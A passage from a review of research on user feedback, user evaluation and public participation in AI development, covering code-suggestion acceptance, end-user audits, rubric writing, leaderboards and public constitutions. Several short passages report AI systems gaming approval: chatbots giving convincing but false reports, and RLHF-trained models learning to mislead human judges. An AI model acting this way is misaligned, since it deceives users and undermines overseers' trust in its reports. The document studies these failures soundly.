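A smaller set of conversations contained signs that harm had already happened. Ratings were still above average when people had adopted a false belief. They were well below average when people had acted on the chatbot's advice or adopted its judgments in ways that weren't true to their values, apparently because many of these people had expressed regret. People can give a bad answer a low rating if they discover the problem before they rate it, but a thumbs-up from someone who hasn't discovered it is weak evidence that the answer was good for them.

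Users also choose whether to rate conversations, so those who do may differ from those who don't. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more cautious reply. A company doesn't have to build users' preferences directly into its model. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to value helpful, honest and harmless answers. When they used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the rate of harmful answers changed little.

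### Corrections inside conversations

People also correct a chatbot while using it, for example by repeating a question or pointing out an error. These corrections are more specific than a thumbs-down, and they take no extra effort because the user is already trying to get a better answer. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) used 1,000 examples from public collections of conversations to test whether these corrections are useful.

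A language model first classified each correction by whether it would apply to anyone who asked the same question. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the correction is useful to her but would be wrong for most people. The model classified 47.9% of the corrections as applying to everyone. A person checked 165 of these classifications and agreed with 86%.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then asked two models to improve the original answers, with and without the user's correction. The larger model fixed the problem 89% of the time with the correction and 70% without it, while the smaller model fixed it 53% and 26% of the time. The comparison is somewhat circular, because a fix counted as successful if it addressed the user's correction, which the models were shown in only one of the two conditions. A language model judged the fixes, and on these real conversations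 it agreed only weakly with human judges (a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

A second test avoids most of these problems. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in good answers, such as swapping cause and effect, so that they knew what needed fixing. Simulated user comments raised the larger model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the smaller one's from 43% to 78%. The automated judge agreed well with people in this test (kappa of 0.81).

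Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found a reason why earlier researchers might have underrated users' corrections. Developers often use a language model as a judge to pick the better of two answers. The researchers did this with the planted errors, using only pairs in which the answer written with feedback fixed the error and the answer written without it did not. The judge picked the corrected answer 81% of the time when the smaller model had written both, but only 55% of the time when the larger model had. A judge that can't detect an error has no reason to prefer the answer that fixes it, so developers who rely on such judges may discard feedback in the very cases where users have knowledge that the model lacks.

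The work above concerns revising individual answers, whereas *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trains models on people's conversations and the comments they make in them. The trained models did clearly better on measures of how well they served each user. Feedback specific to one person, such as the request for a vegan recipe, can be useful here. The training used a fixed set of past conversations. The researchers expect larger gains from a model that keeps learning while in use, but such a model could also start shaping the feedback it receives, as the chatbots in Williams and colleagues' simulations did.

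Developers who use conversation logs as feedback have to interpret many kinds of behavior. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) describes five kinds in the logs of a shopping assistant: complaining that the assistant ignored a requirement, adding a requirement it could have inferred, rejecting a suggestion without saying why, revealing a preference by comparing products, and changing the subject or giving up. A complaint about an ignored requirement shows developers what to fix, but a user who gives up may have disliked the suggestions or run out of time. When the user sends no further message, the researchers use whether she bought something, which also depends on prices and on whether she needed the product.

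Logs are likely to miss some of the worst failures. Several participants in *Feedback by Design* (2026) said that when a conversation goes badly enough, they start a new one instead of correcting the chatbot. Others found it hard to explain why an answer was wrong. A log may therefore contain detailed corrections of minor errors but none for an answer so poor that the user abandoned the conversation.

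### Accepted and rejected code

Many code editors suggest the next few words or lines as programmers type. Programmers constantly give feedback on these suggestions by pressing Tab to accept them or typing on to ignore them. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which programmers rejected about 70% of the suggestions from GitHub Copilot, an early tool of this kind.

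Cursor, which makes a code editor, uses programmers' responses to its code suggestions to train the model that generates them. It handles more than 400 million requests a day and releases new versions frequently throughout the day, so it can learn from how people respond to a recent version. This brings large-scale training closer to the quick cycles of interactive machine learning, except that each programmer's responses change a model that everyone shares.

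Cursor's model learns when to show a suggestion as well as what to suggest. According to a summary by Plushcap, Cursor aims to show only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance. A simple reward with this effect would be 3 points for an accepted suggestion, −1 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 3p − (1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 0.25.

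Cursor reports that its new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If programmers had previously accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions, they would now see 790 and accept about 303. Rejected suggestions would fall from 700 to about 487, which would help anyone who finds them distracting. The higher acceptance rate doesn't show that the suggested code got better, since a model can raise the rate just by withholding its less promising suggestions.

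Keystrokes are also an ambiguous sign of what a programmer thinks of a suggestion. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of the method that counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. The training therefore treats a long suggestion as rejected if the programmer spends 12 seconds reading it before accepting it, and treats a suggestion as approved even if the programmer accepts it and deletes it a minute later.

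GitHub deals with the second problem by also measuring how much accepted code people keep. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a newer Copilot model had a 12% higher acceptance rate and that programmers accepted and kept 20% more characters. But it also generated text three times as fast. Programmers may be more likely to accept a suggestion that arrives before they have typed the line themselves, so the figures don't show how much of the gain came from the quality of the suggestions and how much from their speed.

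Both companies chose which figures to publish, and neither has much reason to publicize a model whose acceptance rate fell. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a newsletter about the software industry, similarly notes that Cursor, which published figures on what different models cost, has an incentive to make its own model look cheapest. Those figures also show higher acceptance rates for more expensive models. These models may well write better code, but programmers also choose a model for each job, so the rates don't compare the models on the same work.

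Acceptance is a less reliable sign of good work when a coding agent carries out a whole task. A programmer who accepts one line has usually read it, but someone who approves an hour of an agent's work may have read only its summary, much as Williams and colleagues' simulated travelers saw the chatbot's message but not the failed booking. If a developer trains the agent on that approval, it gets the same reward for a convincing report as for finished work. Checks that don't depend on the user's impression can help, such as running the code's tests or confirming that the airline has the reservation. Recording when users interrupt can also help, because an interruption shows roughly where the work went wrong, while approval or rejection at the end applies to the whole task.

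## Users as evaluators

A programmer who approves an agent's work is deciding whether it is good enough. Practitioners make the same decision about a whole model, mainly from its score on a held-out test set. Users can help evaluate a model by trying it out, choosing test cases, looking for faults, writing the standard it is judged by, or voting. Their verdict deserves more weight if they can recognize a good result.

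### Judging an instrument by playing it

Musicians can usually evaluate the models they train. In *Human Model Evaluation in Interactive Supervised Learning*, Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman (2011) studied how people evaluated models they had trained in Wekinator, a program for building gesture-controlled instruments. Seven composers used it over ten weeks, and 21 students used it for a course assignment. A professional cellist used it to build eight classifiers that recognized aspects of her bowing, such as direction and speed, from sensors in the bow.

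The composers and students could check a model by playing it or by asking for its cross-validation accuracy. Cross-validation splits the training examples into parts, trains a model on all but one part, and tests it on the part left out. It repeats this until it has tested on every part, then averages the results. Cross-validation took about a second, but the composers never used it. The students used it about once per task and played their models about five times.

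The cellist rated every version of her classifiers from 1 to 10. Fiebrink and colleagues later compared her ratings with cross-validation accuracy on the six tasks for which she had trained at least three versions:

| What the classifier recognized | Correlation between rating and accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Bow direction | −0.74 |
| Horizontal position | −0.59 |
| Bow on or off the string | −0.50 |
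| Vertical position | −0.44 |
| Speed | 0.65 |
| Type of stroke | 0.93 |

On four tasks, the versions she preferred tended to have lower accuracy. The cause was faulty training examples. In an early set for horizontal position, every example of one class had the wrong label. The model learned the wrong labels easily, and cross-validation then tested it on examples with the same wrong labels. On other tasks, she had probably varied something else along with the bowing, such as which string she played, and the model learned to recognize that instead. Cross-validation could not detect either problem, but she noticed them when she played.

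Some of these correlations may rest on only three versions, so the explanation is more convincing than the numbers. The explanation is also a reason not to test a model on its user's own training examples, rather than a reason to avoid test sets in general. A separate, correctly labeled recording of the cellist performing would probably have exposed the same faults.

Accuracy also left out much of what the musicians cared about. The cellist wanted a classifier to switch cleanly from one label to the next as her bow moved, and didn't mind exactly where the switch happened. She was more forgiving of mistakes that a human cellist might make. The composers wanted their instruments to surprise them, and some added training examples to make a model more complex. An ordinary accuracy score can't reflect the value of a sound that the composer didn't expect but likes.

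Playing the models also led Wekinator's users to change their goals, and led the cellist to change her technique. Twelve students changed their minds about which gestures to use. The cellist's classifier kept confusing two bouncing strokes, ricochet and spiccato, until she corrected her spiccato, which also improved her sound. She eventually rated six of the eight classifiers 10 and the other two 9, but by then she had also adapted to them.

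Researchers rarely examine both sides of this adaptation. *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (Boukhelifa, Bezerianos and Lutton, 2018) reviewed 19 papers from 2012 to 2017. Most evaluated either the algorithm or people's experience of the interface, and only a few looked closely at how well the person and the machine worked together. The review covered visualization and human-computer interaction, the fields most likely to study users, so the imbalance may be worse elsewhere.

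Boukhelifa and colleagues recommend combining the two kinds of evaluation. They describe a study in which people using a data-cleaning program made fewer errors when it inferred feedback from their edits than when they gave feedback explicitly. The researchers had trouble telling whether the extra errors came from explicit feedback itself or from a hard-to-use interface for giving it.

### Choosing what to test

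The cellist could try a classifier in seconds, but someone whose classifier has sorted a thousand emails can't check them all, and nobody else knows where each one belongs. *You Are the Only Possible Oracle* (Groce, Kulesza and colleagues, 2014) examines ways to pick a few messages that would reveal as many errors as possible.

Groce and colleagues tested three methods for choosing which messages a user should check for classifier errors: picking those the classifier is least sure about, those least like its training examples, or those with the fewest informative words. They compared these with two approaches that might occur to a user, picking typical messages from each folder and picking messages with many informative words. In simulations with three text collections, all three methods beat random choice. The intuitive approaches usually did no better than random, because even a poor classifier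 gets typical messages right. In one case, the classifier was wrong on only 3.5% of all messages but on 63% of those picked for low confidence.

A user who took those 63% as a measure of quality might abandon an excellent classifier. She needs a random sample to estimate how often it errs. Testing messages where confidence is low also misses the cases in which the classifier is confident but wrong. Picking messages unlike the training examples was generally better at finding those cases.

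Groce and colleagues then gave 48 people with little or no computer science background ten minutes with each of four versions of a program. Each time, they checked 200 newsgroup messages that a classifier had sorted with 85% accuracy, which left 30 errors to find:

| How the program suggested messages | Errors found, on average |
| --- | --- |
| No suggestions | 6.5 |
| Low confidence | 12.2 |
| Unlike the training examples | 10.3 |
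| Few informative words | 10.0 |

The three versions with suggestions also extended people's judgments to similar messages with the same label, so an average of 55 actions covered 117 messages. The program was right 92% of the time when it marked a message as correctly sorted, as often as the participants were, but only 19% of the time when it marked one as wrong. The version without suggestions also lacked this feature, so the suggestions may not be the only reason for the extra errors found.

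One of the hardest errors to find was a short message asking for information about the Mission Aviation Fellowship, which the classifier had labeled as computers instead of religion. When the program looked for messages with few informative words, 19 of 23 people found the error. When it looked for low-confidence predictions, only 9 of 24 did, because the classifier's confidence in this label was high. A good method can show a user an error, but to recognize this one, the user still has to know or guess that the fellowship is a religious group.

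### Looking for faults

When experts audit a system, they test for the problems they can think of. In an end-user audit, people who use the system or live with its effects decide what to look for. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) introduces IndieLabel, a tool for such audits, and reports a trial of it on Perspective API, a program that publishers use to flag toxic comments.

Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) explains the procedure. The auditor rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". IndieLabel then takes about 30 seconds to train a model that predicts how she would rate thousands more. She picks a topic, or defines one with a few words, and sees where her predicted ratings differ from Perspective's scores. She looks through the comments, selects some as evidence, and writes a report for the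 developer. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour.

In one study, seventeen people without technical training audited Perspective, a program that detects toxic comments. They found problems that expert audits had already identified, as well as some that had received little attention. For instance, Perspective missed veiled hate and flagged slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed. Because experts had audited the same program, the study offers some direct evidence that users notice different faults than experts do.

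A gap between Perspective's score and an auditor's predicted rating doesn't necessarily mean Perspective is wrong. The prediction is based on about 20 ratings, so the auditor has to check that she actually disagrees with the score. Other users may also disagree with her. Some participants objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when someone used it as an insult, while others wanted it removed in every case. Perspective can't satisfy both groups, so its developer has to choose between them.

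Audits of this kind remain uncommon. *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel*, a public introduction to the tool, says that users discover harms "far too rarely" and attributes this to a lack of computing skills, time and resources. According to *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a study of audit tools for teachers in Hawai‘i, practitioners still recruit user-auditors through crowdwork platforms, which may not produce the best results. It adds that researchers have paid less attention to tools for particular communities and the harms they experience.

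### Choosing a jury

Developers of most classifiers settle disagreements like the one over the slur by majority vote. Several annotators label each comment, and the model is trained to treat the most common label as the right answer. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, cite research in which more than a third of annotators, on average, disagreed with a verdict that a comment was toxic. They propose making explicit the choice of whose opinion counts.

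"Jury Learning" trains a model to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment. The person running the classifier then specifies a jury, such as six women and six men divided evenly among four ethnic groups. The program draws annotators who fit the description, predicts their ratings, and averages them. It repeats this with new draws and takes the median of the averages as the verdict. It also shows which jurors would dissent and can find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

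Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. Compared with the annotators in a large dataset of toxic comments, the juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifier's decisions. The jury model predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard model.

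The 14% shows that the choice of jury affects the decisions, but not that the new decisions were better. The jurors also never meet. The program predicts how people who labeled earlier comments would judge another one, so they can't discuss it or change their minds. If a dataset contains very few non-binary annotators, giving them more seats mostly gives more weight to the same few people. Moderators, rather than commenters, decide who sits on the jury.

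Jury learning needs a dataset that records who gave each label and some information about each annotator. Developers who pool people's ratings without this information can't later estimate how a different group would have judged. IndieLabel depends on similar data because it predicts an auditor's ratings from those of the annotators whose labels trained Perspective.

### Writing the standard

Grading a language model's output requires criteria, and people often have to invent their own. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes EvalGen, a tool that helps them do so. A language model suggests criteria, such as a word limit or a positive tone, and the person edits them. The model then writes several possible checks for each criterion, either as short programs or as instructions for another language model. While the model writes the checks,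 the person marks sample outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match those marks.

It measures the match with two quantities. Coverage, c, is the share of bad outputs that the checks reject. The false failure rate, f, is the share of good outputs that they also reject. EvalGen combines them much as F1 combines precision and recall:

alignment = 2 × c × (1 − f) / (c + 1 − f)

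Shankar and colleagues tested EvalGen on 100 product descriptions, 49 of them bad, using criteria they had chosen themselves. EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad descriptions. SPADE, a fully automatic tool, generated nine checks that caught 49%. Both tools rejected 39% of the good descriptions, so EvalGen's alignment score was 0.66 and SPADE's was 0.54. On a second task, extracting information from doctors' calls, the tools did equally well, each missing two-thirds of the bad outputs. Human criteria helped on one task, but the resulting checks still need supervision.

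Nine practitioners then used EvalGen to write checks for a program that picked out well-known names in tweets. As they graded, they kept revising their criteria, and some went back and changed earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they partly work out the criteria by grading. Both participants who began by grading some outputs found this useful, and another said everyone should have to look at 20 examples before starting.

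End users' criteria would probably change as they grade, too. Suppose someone decides that an email is important if it needs a reply. The tenth message she grades says that tomorrow's meeting is canceled. It needs no reply, but she would hate to miss it. She broadens her definition and has to regrade the first nine. Any accuracy score she calculated earlier used a standard she no longer holds. Changing the standard after seeing the output can also be a way to excuse the model's mistakes. One precaution is to set some outputs aside and grade them only once the criteria have settled.

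A list of criteria can also grow when a language model writes it. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a training method that derives new criteria by comparing answers. As new weaknesses appeared, the method added rules such as avoiding needless detail.

Researchers call such a list a rubric, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports that language models now write most of them. It warns that a poor rubric can be worse than none. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), short criteria written by experts worked best when they included a concrete example. Having a language model expand the criteria lowered the automated grader's agreement with people by 15–20%. A user who writes one clear sentence with an example may therefore gain little from asking a chatbot to expand it.

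### Voting on models

Public comparison sites require much less of users. On Chatbot Arena, the best known, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one. The site then reveals the models' names. It converts the votes into scores with the same kind of formula that reward models use. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the time.

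*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., April 2025) reported that some companies could privately test many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best result. It counted 27 private versions from Meta in the period before it released Llama 4. It also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, which a company can use to train models that suit the site's voters.

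The site's operators replied that the critique contained factual errors, that any company could submit as many versions as it liked, and that the rankings reflected visitors' actual preferences. Unlimited submissions still favor companies that can afford to build 27 versions. If all 27 are equally good and chance in the voting shifts each score by a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Fresh votes after the release would remove that error, but the company would still benefit from having picked the version that best suits the site's visitors, who may want different things from other users.

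The ranking also has the weaknesses of approval as a measure, including the preference for agreement that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found among the site's voters. A vote doesn't show whether the visitor checked the answer or was able to check it.

### Work that users cannot check

People may be unable to judge work that is beyond their own skill. The musicians did not have this problem, because an instrument was by definition a success if it satisfied its player. But a student who asks a chatbot to explain a biology paper knows whether the explanation was clear and may not know whether it was true.

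In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) collected evidence of both kinds of judgment from 26 students, who used a browser extension to report on their ChatGPT conversations. Over two weeks, the students described what they had wanted and how each conversation went, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Satisfaction averaged 4.19 across the 194 usable reports, but 23.1% of the conversations had failed according to the students' notes or ratings.

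The students' notes described problems that their ratings did not reflect. One student sent 16 follow-up messages and rated the conversation 4, but noted that about 10% of the content was inaccurate. Conversations with follow-ups failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for those without, so a long conversation may be a sign of trouble rather than interest. The students chose which conversations to report, so the overall failure rate may differ from the rate in their ordinary use.

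The average rating was 2.80 when the chatbot had misunderstood the request and 3.57 when it had made a factual error. Ojewale and colleagues suspect that people often noticed only some of the errors. They regard the seven conversations with recorded factual errors as a minimum, since a student who believed a false answer would have reported a success.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this more directly, because the researchers knew the right answers. They trained language models with rewards based on human approval, then gave people a few minutes to judge each answer. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted incorrect answers rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 points on programming problems. People might have caught more of the errors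 with more time or the means to test the code thoroughly.

Help can make people much more accurate judges. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also from 2024, Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked people questions about stories they had not read. Two language models that had read the story argued for opposite answers and quoted from it. People chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without help. Part of that gain must come from the quotations, which gave people information they otherwise lacked. Each question also had a right answer in the text, unlike much of what people ask a chatbot.

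Another response is to let a language model do the judging, but a judge that scores well on average may not be applying the user's criteria. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a collection of health questions and answers with written grading criteria. The researchers kept each answer the same and reversed the criterion, which should have reversed the verdict. The verdict reversed in only 16.8% of cases in the Gemma test and 32.2% in the Llama test. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty despite a manual check, but that is unlikely to explain so many unchanged verdicts.

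Agreement among automated judges does not guarantee that they agree with people. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a language model clarified grading criteria without seeing any human judgments. The automated judges then agreed more with one another, but not more with people.

These results support dividing the work according to what each person can check. The student can say whether an explanation answered her question, and a biologist can say whether it was correct. When no expert is available, a user can sometimes test the result by running the code or looking up the source. One student in the MonitrLLM study checked 25 references the chatbot had supplied and found only four useful.

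## Projects that brought users in early, and surveys of practice

By the time users evaluate a finished model, someone else has usually chosen its goal, data and rules. Some projects ask people about these choices before training begins. Two of the best documented produced a food charity's matching algorithm and a chatbot trained on principles that members of the public wrote.

### A food charity's matching rule

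412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, passes surplus food from shops and canteens to organizations such as food pantries. When a donor calls, a dispatcher on its staff picks a recipient, and a volunteer drives the food there. Dispatchers often chose for convenience, and 20% of the recipients were getting 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm that would spread the food more fairly and reduce the dispatchers' workload.

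*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year-long project that helped people connected with a charity that distributes donated food decide how to balance need against distance. Donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so sending more food to poor neighborhoods can mean longer drives. Of the 23 people who started, 15 completed every session.

The researchers took the model's features from earlier interviews about what a fair allocation should consider. They kept the factors that people had mentioned most often and that had reliable data. The final eight features included travel time, the poverty rate in the recipient's neighborhood, and the number of weeks since the recipient last received a donation.

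Each participant then made 40 to 50 choices between pairs of imaginary recipients, from which a program built a model of how much each factor mattered to them. Those who continued could also write a scoring rule by hand. After comparing the two on 50 new choices, ten people kept the learned model and five kept their own rule. One of the five kept his rule even though it predicted 76% of his choices and the learned model predicted 90%. He thought a policy should follow from principles rather than case-by-case decisions.

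The method also affected what people said they wanted. When one staff member chose between pairs, she thought of her daily work and focused on practical matters such as travel time, but she favored recipients in poorer areas when she wrote a rule. She eventually kept the learned model, but a project that had used only scoring rules would have recorded a different preference.

To combine the models, Lee and colleagues used the Borda rule, a voting method in which each model ranks every possible recipient. With three recipients, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1, and a third place 0. Participants also said how much each group's vote should count, and the researchers averaged their answers:

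| Group | Participants | Share of the vote | Share per participant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charity staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3% |
| Recipient organizations | 8 | 24% | 3.0% |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2% |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8% |

Suppose the staff rank three pantries in the order A, B, C, the recipients and donors rank them C, B, A, and the volunteers rank them B, C, A. For every 100 votes, A gets 92 points, C gets 89, and B gets 119. B wins because nobody ranked it last, even though only the volunteers ranked it first.

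Most participants gave the staff the largest share of the vote because the staff knew the whole operation. The staff, who already controlled the donations, therefore kept nearly half of the vote, though the other groups had agreed to this. A dispatcher would still make each decision, choosing from the algorithm's top twelve recommendations.

Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every organization receives the same number of donations and 100 if one receives them all. The index was 68 under the dispatchers and 42 under the algorithm. The median poverty rate in the areas receiving food rose from 18.3% to 21.6%, and the median trip fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5.

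Picking at random from the organizations that could take each donation gave an even lower Gini index of 32. Much of the gain in equality may therefore have come simply from abandoning the dispatchers' habits. The shift towards poorer areas is better evidence of the participants' influence, since random choice would not favor those areas. But the researchers did not test an algorithm that the staff designed alone using the same eight factors, so the simulation can't show what the other groups contributed. The simulation also can't show whether volunteers would have accepted the trips.

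The charity's staff had assumed that volunteers cared mainly about short drives, but some of the volunteers' models gave equal weight to the recipients' needs. Through the project, staff also discovered that they disagreed among themselves, for instance about whether to favor large organizations.

Participants generally considered the resulting algorithm fair, and eight came to view the charity more favorably or sympathetically. One volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food. She had learned something true about how the charity worked, so her lower trust isn't a sign that the process failed.

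The people who eat the food did not take part. The charity had no contact details for them, and the researchers thought they knew too little about the deliveries to judge the effects on everyone involved. Employees of the recipient organizations spoke for them. The paper also ends before the charity put the algorithm into use.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

A chatbot has too many users for each to spend hours building a model of their views. In Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic uses, a language model compares possible answers using a written list of principles called a constitution. Its judgments replace some of the human ratings used in training. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public to supply the principles. The researchers came from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research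 organization.

The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, matching the population by age, gender, income and region. They excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because such people had given poor data in a pilot. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding one. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, which the researchers cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and requests that a constitution could not fulfill.

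To choose among these, the researchers used an algorithm that sorted participants into two groups based on how they had voted. Each statement's score was

score = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to be included. Group A was nearly twice as large as group B. If 95% of group A and 70% of group B agree with a statement, its overall support is about 86%, but its score is only 0.67, so it is excluded. If 86% of each group agree, overall support is the same, but the score is 0.74 and the statement is included.

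*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, which also binds users who disagree with the result. The scoring formula partly addresses this, since a large majority can't outvote a group that strongly objects. But it protects only the groups that the algorithm finds, so a religious or ethnic minority whose members are spread across both groups gets no protection.

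The researchers made other choices that affected the result. They wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, merged similar statements, and reworded the selected ones as instructions. They set the threshold so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's existing one. About half of the concepts appeared in both. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities.

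Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The ratings in the table come from paid raters, who compared the models with each other and with Claude Instant 1.2, an existing Anthropic model whose score was set at 0:

| Measure | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge (MMLU test) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K test) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
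| Helpfulness rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harm rating | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The paper calls the last measure "harmfulness" in its table and "harmlessness" in its text, so it is unclear which model the raters considered safer. The difference is small either way, because a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons.

The public model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of social stereotypes, with a comparatively large improvement for disability. However, its answers to opinion questions resembled those of Americans slightly less, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every political group. The researchers think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, in keeping with the public's wish for impartiality.

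This comparison is much stronger than most evidence about participation, because the two models had the same data, settings and number of training steps. But it tests one list of principles against another. Anthropic's staff could have added a principle about disability themselves, and the model might have improved just as much. They had not, which is a modest argument for asking the public.

Nobody directly measured whether the public model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) identified this as a general gap in Constitutional AI research. Huang and colleagues also didn't specify how the model should resolve conflicts between principles, and they recruited the raters separately from the people who had written the principles. The study therefore doesn't show whether those who wrote the principles would have recognized the model as the one they had asked for.

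### OpenAI's public survey

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a project that asked people about examples instead of principles. The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English and roughly a third of whom were in the United States. Each participant saw 5 to 20 requests on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices.

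OpenAI compared these preferences with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, by having a language model rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. If that figure counts pairs of answers, random guessing would have given 50%. The ranking model had been trained on earlier data about human preferences, so it may have agreed with people for reasons unrelated to the Spec. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

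Researchers and a language model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the preferences OpenAI did not adopt included tailored political content and erotica for adults. OpenAI explained that its reviewers had considered risks its data could not show, such as mass manipulation.

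That concern is reasonable, because someone judging a single political message has no reason to consider what happens when a program sends a million. But it also means participants had influence only where the company agreed with them. OpenAI did not ask whether the final proposals matched what they had meant, and it acknowledged that such an automated process might not seem legitimate enough. It reported changes to the document, but not whether its models behaved differently afterwards or whether users noticed.

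Both companies looked mainly for points of agreement. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording disagreement as well. It concerns "sovereign" models, which a country develops to avoid relying on the norms of the leading companies. Such a model's constitution would mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined, and people would keep revising the document as they tested it. The labels would at least show users which rules their fellow citizens dispute, but developers would still have to decide how the model should behave when a contested rule applies.

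### Who writes the reports

The organizers of all three projects also wrote the reports on them. At 412 Food Rescue, the researchers who had built the algorithm interviewed participants about whether it was fair. Participants had worked with the researchers for up to a year, and one said he thought the algorithm was fair because he had come to trust them. He no doubt meant it, but an independent interviewer might have heard more complaints.

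Organizers also choose which projects to write about. A team whose participants quit or whose managers ignored the results has less to publish and less reason to publish, so successful projects are probably overrepresented in the literature.

A better test would have two teams build the same system, one with participants and one without, and compare the results after a year of use. Such tests are rare, partly because they would be expensive. A much cheaper check would be for a charity to ask its participants a year later whether the algorithm still reflects their views, and whether anyone has changed it since.

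### At which stages people take part

Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, reviewed 80 research papers whose authors said they had used participatory methods to design an AI system. They recorded what participants could influence and how long they were involved:

| Finding | Projects, out of 80 |
| --- | --- |
| Participants helped shape the user interface | 80 |
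| Participants had input into the model, such as its features, objective or decision threshold | 8 |
| The project wanted participants to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Participants could rule out using AI | 0 |
| Project leaders chose the participants | 74 |
| The same people took part more than once | 18 |
| Community members took part throughout the lifecycle | 3 |

Users are thus involved mostly in work on the interface, usually after someone else has decided what the system is for. The food charity's project was unusual because participants shaped the model's features and its objective, although the charity had already decided that it wanted an algorithm.

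Delgado and colleagues also placed the projects on a scale from consultation to ownership, much like the one Suresh and colleagues use for foundation models. Most of the projects only consulted people, typically through interviews or surveys.

The review covers only projects that described themselves as participatory, so participation is probably much rarer in AI development as a whole. But the review drew on academic conferences, several devoted to how people use computers, which may explain some of the focus on interfaces, and it would miss community projects that never produced a research paper.

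Delgado and colleagues interviewed 12 authors of these papers, many of whom had wanted to give participants more power but lacked the time or money. One admitted, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", but argued that this was still better than nothing. Another regretted starting with the people who were easiest to reach, because the project had left out the people it was supposed to benefit.

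Researchers often dealt with these limits by using proxies, people or programs that stand in for the participants. In the food charity's project, food pantry employees represented their clients, and each participant's model voted in that person's place. A model can vote on every donation, which no volunteer would have time to do, but it won't reflect changes in the person's opinions until someone updates it.

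Companies appear to involve users less than academic researchers do. For *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed nine people who worked at commercial AI labs and three outside experts. Most were interested in public participation, but few could describe a project at their own company in any detail. The method they mentioned most was consulting people outside the company, generally subject experts rather than members of the public. Groves and colleagues conclude that labs probably make little use of participation and that it gives participants no power to decide anything.

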